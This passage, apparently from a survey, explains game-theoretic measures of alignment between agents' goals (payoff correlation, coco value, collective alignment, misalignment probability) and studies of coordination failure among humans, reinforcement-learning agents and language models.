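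All these distances require two reward functions, and people usually cannot write theirs down. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, therefore compare a person's choices with a reward function. The person picks the course of events they prefer from each of many pairs, and the researchers check whether the reward function rates the same one more highly. If there are no ties, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

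The coefficient uses only rankings, but it can still reflect different attitudes to risk if the options include gambles. In the earlier example of two robots with a shared tank, one robot's utilities for full, half-full and empty are 10, 8 and 0, and the other's are 10, 2 and 0. They rank the three levels the same way, so the coefficient is 1. If we add a coin toss between full and empty, there are six pairs of options, and the robots disagree only about whether half-full is better than the toss. The coefficient falls to (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

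In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 specialists to set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Machines trained on these reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average if the specialist had seen the coefficient while working, and 20% otherwise. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. They also trained reward functions to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. In three simulated tasks, these did at least as well as reward functions trained with the standard method.

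A reward function that is closer to the right one does not always lead to better behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes a reward function for a simulated robot, then revises it based on the trained robot's behaviour. On ten robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward function was about 0.2 for three of the systems and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random functions. But revision did not bring the functions closer to the benchmark's, and a function's distance was almost unrelated to the robot's success (a rank correlation of −0.08). EPIC's guarantee applies to the best possible policies, and robots with limited training may do better with a reward that is easier to learn from.

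### Do language models want the same things?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) applied a measure of this kind to the preferences of language models. Its researchers repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and used the answers to estimate each model's utilities for 500 outcomes. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the utilities of each pair of models, which equals payoff correlation if each model's average utility is 0. Larger models had more similar utilities. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping data.

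The choice of outcomes determines the weighting here, since each of the 500 counts equally and no others count. Their wording also matters. In one outcome, "You receive a pet parrot", "you" refers to whichever model is answering. Two models that both give this outcome a high utility have the same self-referring goal, but they would be rivals if there were only one parrot. "AIs gain the legal right to own property" describes the same state of the world whichever model is answering, so agreement about it is better evidence of a shared goal.

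## Measuring alignment across a whole group

The average alignment score across all pairs of agents can understate the conflict in a group. Suppose ten robots compete for one prize, and each outcome is a win for a different robot. With equal weights on the outcomes, the payoff correlation between any two robots is only −0.11. That is close to the 0 expected for robots with unrelated goals, even though no robot can gain except at another's expense. The correlation is this weak because three or more agents can't all have opposite preferences. If A's preferences are the opposite of both B's and C's, then B and C want the same thing. In a group of *n* agents, the average correlation can't fall below −1/(*n* − 1).

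An alternative is to compare what the agents want with what the group as a whole could achieve.

### The best total and everyone's favourite outcome

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner start from two simple facts. No outcome can have a higher total payoff than the best total in the game. And the best total can't be higher than what the agents would get altogether if each could somehow have its own favourite outcome at the same time. For any outcome *s*,

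Σ *u*ᵢ(*s*) ≤ max Σ *u*ᵢ ≤ Σ max *u*ᵢ.

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' payoffs total 2 if both defect and 6, the highest possible total, if both cooperate. Each agent gets its best payoff, 4, when it defects while the other cooperates, so the sum of their best individual payoffs is 8. The gap between 2 and 6 measures the agents' failure to coordinate. The gap between 6 and 8 measures their misalignment, which Stavrianos and Turner write as an alignment score of 6 − 8 = −2, where the highest possible score is 0.

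Every common-payoff game scores 0, so any loss in such a game comes from a failure to coordinate. In the constant-sum version of Schelling's story, the total payoff is always 1, but the payoffs from each player's favourite outcome add up to 2, so the score is −1. The coordination gap is 0 whatever Holmes and Moriarty do. Sourbut and colleagues make the same comparison with averages, noting that two cars would ideally get 6 each but can average only 4.

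A group scores 0 whenever one outcome is everybody's favourite, even if their preferences otherwise differ. In the Stag Hunt that Columbus and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives both players their highest payoff of 4, so the score is 0, although the payoff correlation is only 0.2. That may be acceptable for some purposes. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), a study of groups of language models, also counts the Stag Hunt as "relatively aligned", because copying what most agents do is broadly good for the group. But the score does not reflect the doubt about the other player that can lead people to defect in this game.

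The score also has no lower bound and depends on the units of the payoffs. If we multiply every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 1,000, the score becomes −2,000, though the agents agree as much as before.

### Splitting a game into common and competitive parts

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split any two-agent game into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. If *A* and *B* are the tables of the two agents' payoffs, then

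(*A*, *B*) = ((*A* + *B*)/2, (*A* + *B*)/2) + ((*A* − *B*)/2, (*B* − *A*)/2).

The common part gives both agents the average of their payoffs. The competitive part is how far each agent's payoff is above or below that average.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Payoffs | Common part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Only agent 1 cooperates** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | −2, 2 |
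| **Only agent 2 cooperates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

We can turn the split into a score by comparing how much each part varies. Agent 1's common payoffs differ from their average of 2 by 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. The squares for the competitive part add up to 8. The score is the difference between these two totals divided by their sum, (2 − 8)/(2 + 8) = −0.6. A little algebra shows that this score always equals Kelley and Thibaut's index of correspondence.

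Kalai and Kalai instead used the split to work out what an impartial arbitrator should award each player if the players can sign binding agreements and pay each other. Their answer, the cooperative-competitive or "coco" value, adds the best payoff in the common part to what each player can guarantee itself in the competitive part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best common payoff is 3. Defecting is best for both players in the competitive part and gives each of them 0, so the coco value is 3 each.

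In their main example, which is less symmetrical, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. Without cooperating, both go to the beach and make $50 and $100. They could make $240 between them if the first went to the airport and the second to the beach, so the common part is worth $120 to each. In the competitive part, both would go to the beach, where the second seller makes $25 more than their average and the first $25 less. The value is therefore $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second. They get these amounts if they go to separate places and the second pays the first $55.

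The value doesn't measure alignment by itself. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a value of 3 each, but so does a common-payoff game in which the agents can get at most 3 each. The split into cooperative and competitive parts is more informative, but it can show a conflict between agents with identical preferences. Suppose a woman can water a lawn, which is worth 1 to her and 5 to the man next door, and a dry lawn is worth 0 to both. Both want her to water it, and the payoff correlation is 1. But the competitive part is not zero, because he gains more than she does. The value is 3 each, so he has to pay her 2 for something she would have done anyway. Kalai and Kalai find this reasonable if the neighbours own the lawn jointly, but suggest that it may be unfair if she owns it and he only enjoys the view.

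### More than two players

The common part is easy to define for a larger group, but Kalai and Kalai's value is not, because a zero-sum game has a single guaranteed result only when there are two sides. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) solves this by dividing the players into two sides in every possible way. A subgroup's threat power is the largest lead in total payoff that its members can guarantee over everyone else by acting together. For each subgroup size, the paper averages the threat power of all the subgroups that include a given player, then averages the results across sizes to get that player's value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent alone has a threat power of 0 and the pair together has 6, so the value is (0 + 6)/2 = 3, as before.

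*Priority Coordination Games* (2026) splits many-agent games differently, into a part that one common objective could reproduce and a part that it could not. The objective has to match each agent's gain from changing its own action, not its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent always gains 1 by switching from cooperating to defecting, so the objective "as many defections as possible" reproduces both agents' incentives perfectly, even though both agents prefer no defections to two.

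In the larger games that give the paper its title, agents compete over who goes first, and when two agents conflict, one gains what the other loses. If each agent conflicts with nine others, the best common objective still reproduces the agents' incentives with a squared error of only 10%. A group can therefore behave almost as if it had one objective even when every interaction in it is a contest, so inferring shared goals from behaviour alone can be misleading.

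### Collective alignment

Sourbut and colleagues compare each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total welfare. They standardise each agent's payoffs as they do for individual alignment, subtracting the average *c*ᵢ and dividing by the length *m*ᵢ to get a list *v*ᵢ. Here they also use *m*ᵢ as a measure of how strong the agent's preferences are. The imaginary agent's list is

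*g* = Σ(*u*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / Σ *m*ᵢ,

and collective alignment is

CA = 1 − Σ (*m*ᵢ / Σ *m*ⱼ) × (length of *g* − *v*ᵢ).

To compute the score, we measure each agent's distance from the group's welfare, average these distances with more weight on agents with stronger preferences, and subtract the result from 1. The score is 1 only if all the agents have identical preferences. In a constant-sum game, *g* is a list of zeros, so every agent is at a distance of 1 and the score is 0. The ten robots competing for one prize therefore score 0, which describes their situation much better than a correlation of −0.11.

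For the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the outcomes in the table's order, *g* is (0.32, 0, 0, −0.32). Its distance from agent 1's standardised list, (0.32, −0.63, 0.63, −0.32), is 0.89. Agent 2's list is equally far from *g*, so collective alignment is about 0.11.

This is the same as the individual-alignment score for the two agents' preferences, which is no accident. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the agents' shares of the total strength, and IA is the individual-alignment score between them, then for two agents

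CA = 1 − 4*p*₁*p*₂(1 − IA).

When the agents' preferences are equally strong, 4*p*₁*p*₂ is 1 and the two scores are equal, but collective alignment is higher when one agent's preferences are much stronger. Sourbut and colleagues weight the agents this way because an agent with more at stake matters more to the group's welfare, so its disagreement with the group should matter more.

That makes sense if the units are comparable, but it can give an odd result. If we multiply agent 1's payoffs by ten, collective alignment rises from 0.11 to 0.70, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The total now depends almost entirely on agent 1, who therefore agrees with it, while agent 2's preferences get only one eleventh of the weight. A group can thus score well because one member's payoffs dominate the total.

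The average can also hide how a group is divided. If nine agents have identical preferences and a tenth has exactly opposite preferences of equal strength, the group scores 0.64. Two opposed camps of five score 0, the same as ten robots competing for one prize, even though each member of a camp has four perfect allies. Anyone planning for coalitions would also need to look at the alignment between each pair of agents.

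### One unlikely jackpot

Suppose the robots in the Prisoner's Dilemma share a depot with an old safe, which opens if both enter a ten-digit code that neither knows. Opening it is a possible outcome, but they will almost certainly never reach it. In one version, the safe contains fuel worth 100 to each robot. In another, it contains a prize worth 100 that only one of them can have. The second version adds two outcomes, one for each possible winner, and the loser gets 0. The table gives every listed outcome equal weight.

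| Game | Best total minus favourites | Coco value | Collective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | −2 | 3 each | 0.11 |
| **With a jackpot for both** | 0 | 100 each | 0.97 |
| **With a jackpot for one** | −100 | 50 each | 0.21 |

A jackpot for both makes the robots look almost perfectly aligned on either alignment score, although they still have every reason to defect. A jackpot for one sharply lowers Stavrianos and Turner's score, because the robots' favourite outcomes are now worth 200 and they can get only half of that. It slightly raises collective alignment, because each robot's payoffs now depend mostly on whether it wins the prize, and the robots agree that all the other outcomes are much worse than winning.

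We can fix the collective alignment score by giving the safe a weight that reflects how unlikely it is to open, which brings the score back to about 0.11 in both cases. Stavrianos and Turner's score has no weights to adjust. They acknowledge that a huge but implausible benefit, such as winning the lottery, can change it drastically, and they don't present it as a definitive measure of alignment. The coco value fails because it assumes that the players can agree on any outcome and then carry it out.

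### When agents act for people

Sourbut and colleagues developed collective alignment for "delegation games", in which each person hands decisions over to one agent and the agents then interact. Their self-driving cars each prefer the autobahn, but in the full example the cars also have passengers. The first passenger would rather take the scenic beachfront road, so the first car's individual alignment is only 1/3. The second passenger's preferences are close to the second car's, which scores 5/6. The two cars' collective alignment is 1/3. (These figures use a simpler measure of length; with the usual one, collective alignment is 0.35.)

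They also measure two kinds of capability. An agent's individual capability is the share of the available payoff range that it secures, given what the others do. If one car is on the autobahn, the other can get 3 by joining it or 2 by taking the beachfront, so a car that averages 2.8 has a capability of 0.8. Collective capability measures how far the agents' welfare rises from the worst equilibrium towards the best achievable level. The cars average 3 in their only equilibrium and 4 at best. If they make no individual mistakes and average 3.5, their collective capability is 0.5.

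Sourbut and colleagues proved that these four measures can vary independently. If we hold any three fixed, we can find a game that gives the fourth whatever value we choose from 0 to 1. For instance, two agents that are perfectly loyal to their owners may still disagree with each other if their owners do.

The main theorem limits how much the people can lose compared with the best average payoff available to them. The limit is the sum of four parts:

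| Part of the limit | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| (4*K*/*n*) Σ *M*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | Agents want different things from the people they act for. |
| *r*(*w*_eq − *w*_err) | Agents make individual mistakes. |
| *r*(1 − CC)(*w*_max − *w*_eq) | Agents fail to cooperate with each other. |
| *R* | Agents give people's interests the wrong relative weights. |

Here *n* is the number of people, *M*ᵢ is the strength of person *i*'s preferences, and CC is collective capability. The agents' average payoff is *w*_max at its best, *w*_eq in the worst equilibrium, and *w*_err in the worst result consistent with their individual mistakes. *K* depends on how we measure length, and *r* converts the agents' units into the people's.

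Suppose two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma delegate to agents that share their payoffs exactly and never make individual mistakes, but have no collective capability. Only the third part remains, and it equals 3 − 1 = 2, which is what each person loses when both agents defect.

Collective alignment (CA) appears mainly in a separate limit on the gap between the average payoff if everyone could have their favourite outcome and the best average they can really achieve. This gap is Stavrianos and Turner's misalignment gap divided by the number of agents, and it is at most (*K*/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ(1 − CA). High collective alignment therefore guarantees a small gap relative to the strength of the agents' preferences, but the gap can also be small when collective alignment is low. In the Stag Hunt, the gap is zero even though collective alignment is only 0.37. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap is 4 − 3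 = 1, while the limit is about 2.8.

### Perfect agents with the wrong weights

Sourbut and colleagues proved that agents with perfect individual alignment and perfect capabilities of both kinds would produce a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. They could not prove that this outcome would give people the highest possible welfare.

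For example, suppose only one of two cars can use a fast road. The road is worth 2 to the first car's passenger, who is slightly late for lunch, and 6 to the second car's passenger, who is on the way to hospital. The first car's payoffs are five times its passenger's, while the second car's are the same as its passenger's. Each car is perfectly aligned with its passenger, because multiplying payoffs by five doesn't change preferences. But the cars maximise the total of their own payoffs, so the first car gets the road, which is worth 10 to it and 6 to the second car. The passengers' total is 2 when it could have been 6. The result is still efficient, since giving the road to the second car would make the first passenger worse off.

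The agents are guaranteed to produce the best total for the people only if the ratio between the strength of an agent's preferences and the strength of its owner's is the same for every pair. Individual alignment can't detect a mismatch in these ratios, because it removes differences in strength before comparing preferences. Better programming alone can't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide how much each person's interests should count, and nobody can work that out from the agents' preferences or the people's.

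People may also have reasons to mislead their own agents. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) studies games in which each person chooses what to report to an agent that acts on it. A person's possible gain from lying depends on how far the agent's action falls short of the best action that some report could have made it take. Across 60,000 random games, this shortfall averaged 1.17, while the shortfall from the best available action averaged 1.64. An agent can therefore play rather badly without giving its owner much reason to lie. But if the owner does lie, comparing the agent's goal with the reported goal will overstate how well the agent serves the owner.

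### Simulations and estimates from data

Sourbut and colleagues tested their results on random games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 and held the others at 0.9, generating 25 games at each step. They then calculated the people's average welfare across the results that agents with those capabilities could reach.

Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. Collective alignment limited how well the people could do, even when everything else was nearly ideal. The general pattern held in further simulations with up to 1,000 outcomes and different fixed values, but the theoretical limits were further from the actual results.

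These simulations show that the measures give sensible results on average, but random payoffs may not represent real interactions well. Traffic and trade have recurring structures that random numbers rarely produce. The simulated agents also couldn't randomise, because no known method could find all the relevant mixed strategies in larger games.

The researchers also tried to estimate the four measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs, using 100 random games at each of several sizes, from 10 to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because it only requires comparing payoffs across the outcomes in the sample. Estimating capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, which the sample may never reveal if they always play equally well. If we only see two cars stuck on the autobahn, we can't tell whether they are unable to take turns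 or have never tried. Watching agents only in groups also tells us little about how well each would do alone.

Sourbut and colleagues therefore assumed that they could observe the agents both alone and together and that no payoff was negative. Even then, the data gave only upper limits on capability. The limit on collective capability is the lowest welfare observed divided by the highest.

The advantage for alignment depends on the data including everyone's payoffs. In practice we usually see only what people and machines do, and have to infer what they want. We lose that advantage if we don't know how capable they are, because a bad choice could be either a mistake or a sign of an unusual preference.

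### The chance that two agents have incompatible goals

All these measures need a payoff for every agent in every outcome, which is hard to obtain for a whole population. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses goals instead. It adapts a model of public controversy and defines misalignment on an issue as the probability that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals. If goals can conflict to a degree, each pair contributes a value between 0 (fully compatible) and 1 (mutually exclusive).

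Suppose 60 of 100 people want a new road, 40 want to keep the field it would cross, and the goals are mutually exclusive. There are 100 × 99 ways to draw two people in order, and 2 × 60 × 40 of them pair people with conflicting goals, so misalignment is 4,800/9,900, or about 0.48. Misalignment is highest when the groups are equal in size. With *G* equal groups in a large population, it approaches (*G* − 1)/*G*, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.75 for four.

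The model combines several issues by multiplying each pair's conflict on an issue by the geometric mean of how much the two agents care about it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then averaging across issues. Two agents can therefore be allies on one issue and opponents on another. In an example with a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation system, misalignment is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, where the system encourages impulse buying. The overall score is 0.26.

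Kierans and colleagues also apply the model to a self-driving car that suddenly meets a pedestrian. The eight issues are events to avoid, such as a collision or running a red light. The researchers took the car's weights from the penalties in a driving simulator and estimated the pedestrian's. Both agents aim to avoid every event, but they may disagree about how, so the researchers assumed various degrees of conflict. The figures below assume complete conflict.

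| Event to avoid | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hitting a pedestrian** | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| **Hitting a vehicle** | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| **Hitting a fixed object** | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| **Running a red light** | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **Ignoring a stop sign** | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Blocking the route** | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **Driving at the wrong speed** | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
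| **Failing to give way** | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The last column averages 0.21, which is the misalignment between one car and one pedestrian. In a population of 500 cars and 500 pedestrians, two random agents are of different kinds about half the time, so the population's misalignment is about 0.11. Kierans and colleagues observe that the score stays low even with complete conflict, because the agents care little about most of the issues.

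The average is misleading here. The car and the pedestrian score 0.70 on the one issue that could kill someone, but averaging in seven lesser issues lowers the score to 0.21. Adding eight more issues on which they agreed completely would halve the average without making the pedestrian any safer. The choice of issues affects this measure as much as the choice of outcomes affects payoff correlation.

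The score also depends on how we describe the goals. By definition, two agents with the same goal have no conflict, so two robots that each want "as much fuel as possible for me" would score 0 even while fighting over the last ten litres. To avoid this, we have to restate self-referring goals as states of the world, such as "robot 1 has the fuel". Agents can also score 0 without wanting the same thing, because in this model an agent with no goal is compatible with everyone, and goals that support each other get no credit.

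The model also leaves out power. If one agent's goal is incompatible with that of 999 others who all agree, misalignment is only 0.002. That may be fair for a lone eccentric in a town of 1,000 people, but the score would be the same if that person controlled the town's water supply.

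## Why agents with the same or nearly the same payoffs still fail to coordinate

Agents can have a perfect alignment score and still do badly together. In a common-payoff game, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it by changing its own action. But a worse outcome may be an equilibrium too, as in the Hi-Lo game. If the payoffs are only nearly identical, the best outcome may not be an equilibrium.

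### The weakest link

The economists van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied groups of 14 to 16 students whose earnings depended on whoever made the least effort. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. In each round, every student chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without communicating, and earned this many dollars:

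0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

After each round, the experimenters announced the group's lowest effort. Some of the possible earnings were:

| | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own effort 7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **Own effort 4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **Own effort 1** | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses 7, everyone earns $1.30, the most anyone can earn. But every other level is also an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it. A player who works harder than the rest pays for the extra effort without raising the minimum, and a player who works less hard lowers the minimum and loses more money than the reduced effort saves.

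The students' choices varied widely at first, then fell. By the tenth round, 72% had reached an effort of 1, which was the most common choice in that round in every session.

Choosing 7 is risky because it earns $1.30 if everyone else chooses 7 but only $0.10 if anyone chooses 1, whereas choosing 1 earns $0.70 for certain. If everyone chooses either 1 or 7, then 7 has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that all the others choose it is above 50%. In a group of 15, if each of the other 14 members independently chooses 7 with probability *q*, then *q*¹⁴ has to be above 0.5, so *q* has to be above 95%. With only one partner, *q* just has to be above 50%.

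Van Huyck and colleagues also had students play the same game in pairs. When partners stayed together, 90% of students reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. Students with a fixed partner had an extra reason to try 7, because it might persuade the partner to do the same.

The students' payoffs were not identical, since each paid for their own effort. If all outcomes are weighted equally, the payoff correlation is 0.41 for a pair and only 0.05 for any two members of a group of 15, although everyone has the same favourite outcome. In another version of the large-group game, effort was free, so everyone earned the same amount in every outcome. There, 84% of students chose an effort of 7 in the first round and 96% did so by the fifth. When the cost of effort returned, 84% of students dropped to an effort of 1 within five rounds.

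Making effort free gives the students identical payoffs, but it also removes the risk of choosing 7, which can then never earn less than a lower level. So this doesn't show that identical payoffs are enough to solve the problem. Suppose instead that effort costs as much as before and the group splits the total cost equally. Payoffs are again identical in every outcome, but a student who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 wastes $0.60 of the group's money, or $0.04 per member in a group of 15. By the same calculation as before, 7 is now the better choice if *q* is above 78%, rather than 95%, but everyone choosing 1 is still an equilibrium.

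The way individual efforts combine also matters. In related experiments that Crawford describes, earnings depended on the group's median effort and on how close a student's own effort was to it. Groups of nine settled at whatever median they had in the first round. A single cautious student can lower a group's minimum but usually has little effect on its median. Crawford argues that this is why high effort is so fragile in the minimum game. Once one member of a large group switches to low effort, low effort pays best for everyone else.

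Other experiments support the importance of risk. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) combined data from eight earlier studies of the two-player Stag Hunt with a new experiment. Players often failed to choose the action that leads to the best outcome, but chose it more often when it was the better choice under a wider range of beliefs about the other player. In a later minimum-effort experiment, *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, players who had chosen more than the minimum tended to lower their effort to it, whatever the stakes or number of rounds.

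### Agents trained apart

Sometimes agents fail to coordinate even though no option is riskier than another, because they have no way to settle on the same one. People often solve such problems with conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) gives David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. Driving on the left is an example, since it works as well as driving on the right if everyone does it.

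In self-play, an AI agent learns by playing with copies of itself, so the copies can adopt any convention that works for them. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so two robots from separate runs crash half the time, even though they have the same goal. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents to work with partners they have not trained with, on the first attempt.

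*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and both receive a reward if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine. But the levers have no labels, so agents from separate training runs have only a one-in-nine chance of choosing the same one, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do much better if both pulled the lever with the 0.9 reward.

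Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, finds this lever. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the agents follow policies π₁ and π₂, and let φ be a relabelling that makes no difference to the game, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. Other-play maximises the average of

*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all such relabellings. A policy of pulling one particular lever that pays 1 scores only 0.11 on this measure, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. A policy of pulling the odd lever scores 0.9. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, provided that the game has no labels that both could rely on.

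"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and share information through a limited number of hints. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one such pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as an instruction to play the second card. Adding other-play raised the average score with agents from other runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which cards were playable.

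In a small test, 20 members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. They may have found the other-play agent's hints easier to understand, but 45% of their games with it still ended early because they made too many mistakes.

Other-play requires the designer to list the relabellings in advance, which can be hard in a complicated game. It is also limited when all the options are alike, because there is no odd one to choose. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses the second problem by letting agents see what their partners are paying attention to, so two agents that have to pick the same card can settle on one during the game.

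Language models have since made much of this problem easier. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave language models the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The models could test their programs only against copies, but their instructions were to write programs that would work well with ones written independently. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked that requires players to agree on a convention while they play, the average scores were:

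| Method | With its own training partner or a copy | With an agent from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 145 | −81 |
| **Other-play** | 121 | −3 |
| **GPT-6 Astra's programs** | 161 | 155 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1's programs** | 174 | 172 |

The models' ability alone does not explain these results. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise their programs' scores with copies instead, the more capable models scored higher with copies, but the gap between their scores with copies and with strangers was larger. A more capable agent can be better at both finding and avoiding private conventions.

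The models may also have done well because they learned from similar text, which would give them similar ideas about what is obvious. Chirra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts in the benchmark, so it was probably not reciting known solutions. But a shared background can help even if it doesn't contain the answer, as it does when strangers have to coordinate.

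Agents that coordinate well with others trained by the same method can still do badly with different partners. In Hanabi, agents trained by one specialised method averaged 24.43 when they played with agents from other runs of that method, but only 4.41 with a program that follows the conventions of a community of human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 with that same program, and 20.25 when the model had read a description of the conventions. The program averages 21.05 with a copy of itself, so reading the description closed most of the gap to that score without changing either side's goal.

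### Choosing goals without negotiating

A convention under which everyone does the same thing doesn't help when agents need to do different things. In Crawford's example, two drivers meet at an intersection, and each gets 1 if one goes and the other stops, and 0 otherwise. If nothing distinguishes their positions, the best rule both can follow is to go with probability one half, which succeeds half the time. Two copies of a program that does not randomise would do worse, because they would always make the same choice. A traffic light solves the problem by giving the drivers different signals, so both can follow the rule "go on green, stop on red".

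Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, turned a problem of this kind into a matching problem. They simulated teams of two to six robots on a grid with as many goals as robots. Each team had to reach all its goals as quickly as possible. A separate copy of the same language model controlled each robot. The copies ranked the goals and exchanged rankings once. If several copies chose the same goal, each copy named the robot that should have it, without further discussion. The robots were numbered, so the copies could agree by giving the same number.

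In one example, robot 1 is three steps from goal G and five from goal H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. Both want G. The payoff to both is minus the number of steps until the last robot arrives, with added penalties if they disagree:

| | Robot 2 names robot 1 | Robot 2 names robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 names robot 1** | −8 | −10 |
| **Robot 1 names robot 2** | −11 | −5 |

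This is similar to the Hi-Lo game, with agreement on robot 2 as the better equilibrium.

Sinishaw and colleagues ran seven language models on 100 maps, five times each, which produced 8,511 conflicts. About 82% of these involved only two robots, which would agree half the time if they answered at random. In the table, "Steps" is the average time until the last robot reached its goal. The fixed rule gives every disputed goal to the robot with the lowest number.

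| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Steps with fixed rule | Steps with model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 12B** | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| **Gemma 4 E4B** | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL 7B** | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| **Ministral 3 8B** | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| **Phi-4 14B** | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

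The payoffs were identical in every conflict, yet agreement ranged from 60.6% to 99.0%. The robots in a conflict received the same description except for which robot they were, and the models ran at a setting that removes almost all randomness from their answers. So when two copies of a model disagreed, it was probably because the model answered differently depending on which robot it was answering for.

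Agents can also agree and still get a poor result. The fixed rule always produces agreement, but it was slower on average for every model because it doesn't account for distance. Qwen2.5-VL's copies agreed on 95.9% of conflicts but ranked the goals so poorly that they had more than twice as many conflicts as either Gemma model. The Gemma teams came close to the best possible assignment, which would have taken 13.17 steps on average.

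The test conditions favoured coordination, because the agents were copies of one model, were told so in their instructions, had the same map and had exchanged rankings. All seven models were small enough to run on local computers, so the low scores do not reflect what the best current models can do.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

In all these games, the best outcome was an equilibrium that agents could fail to reach. The Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu published in 1994, has no good equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version in which two AI agents each provide part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, so overall quality *q* is the lower of the two choices. Each agent's payoff is *q* plus a bonus, which is 4 if its own quality is lower than the other's, 2 if they are equal and 0 if it is higher.

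If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. But an agent that switches to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The same temptation exists at every level above 0:

| Quality both agents choose | Payoff to each | Payoff to one agent if it goes one level lower |
|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9 | 10 |
| **6** | 8 | 9 |
| **5** | 7 | 8 |
| **4** | 6 | 7 |
| **3** | 5 | 6 |
| **2** | 4 | 5 |
| **1** | 3 | 4 |
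| **0** | 2 | – |

When both agents choose 0, neither can go lower, and an agent that chose a higher quality would lose its bonus of 2. Both choosing 0 is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer to match at any higher quality.

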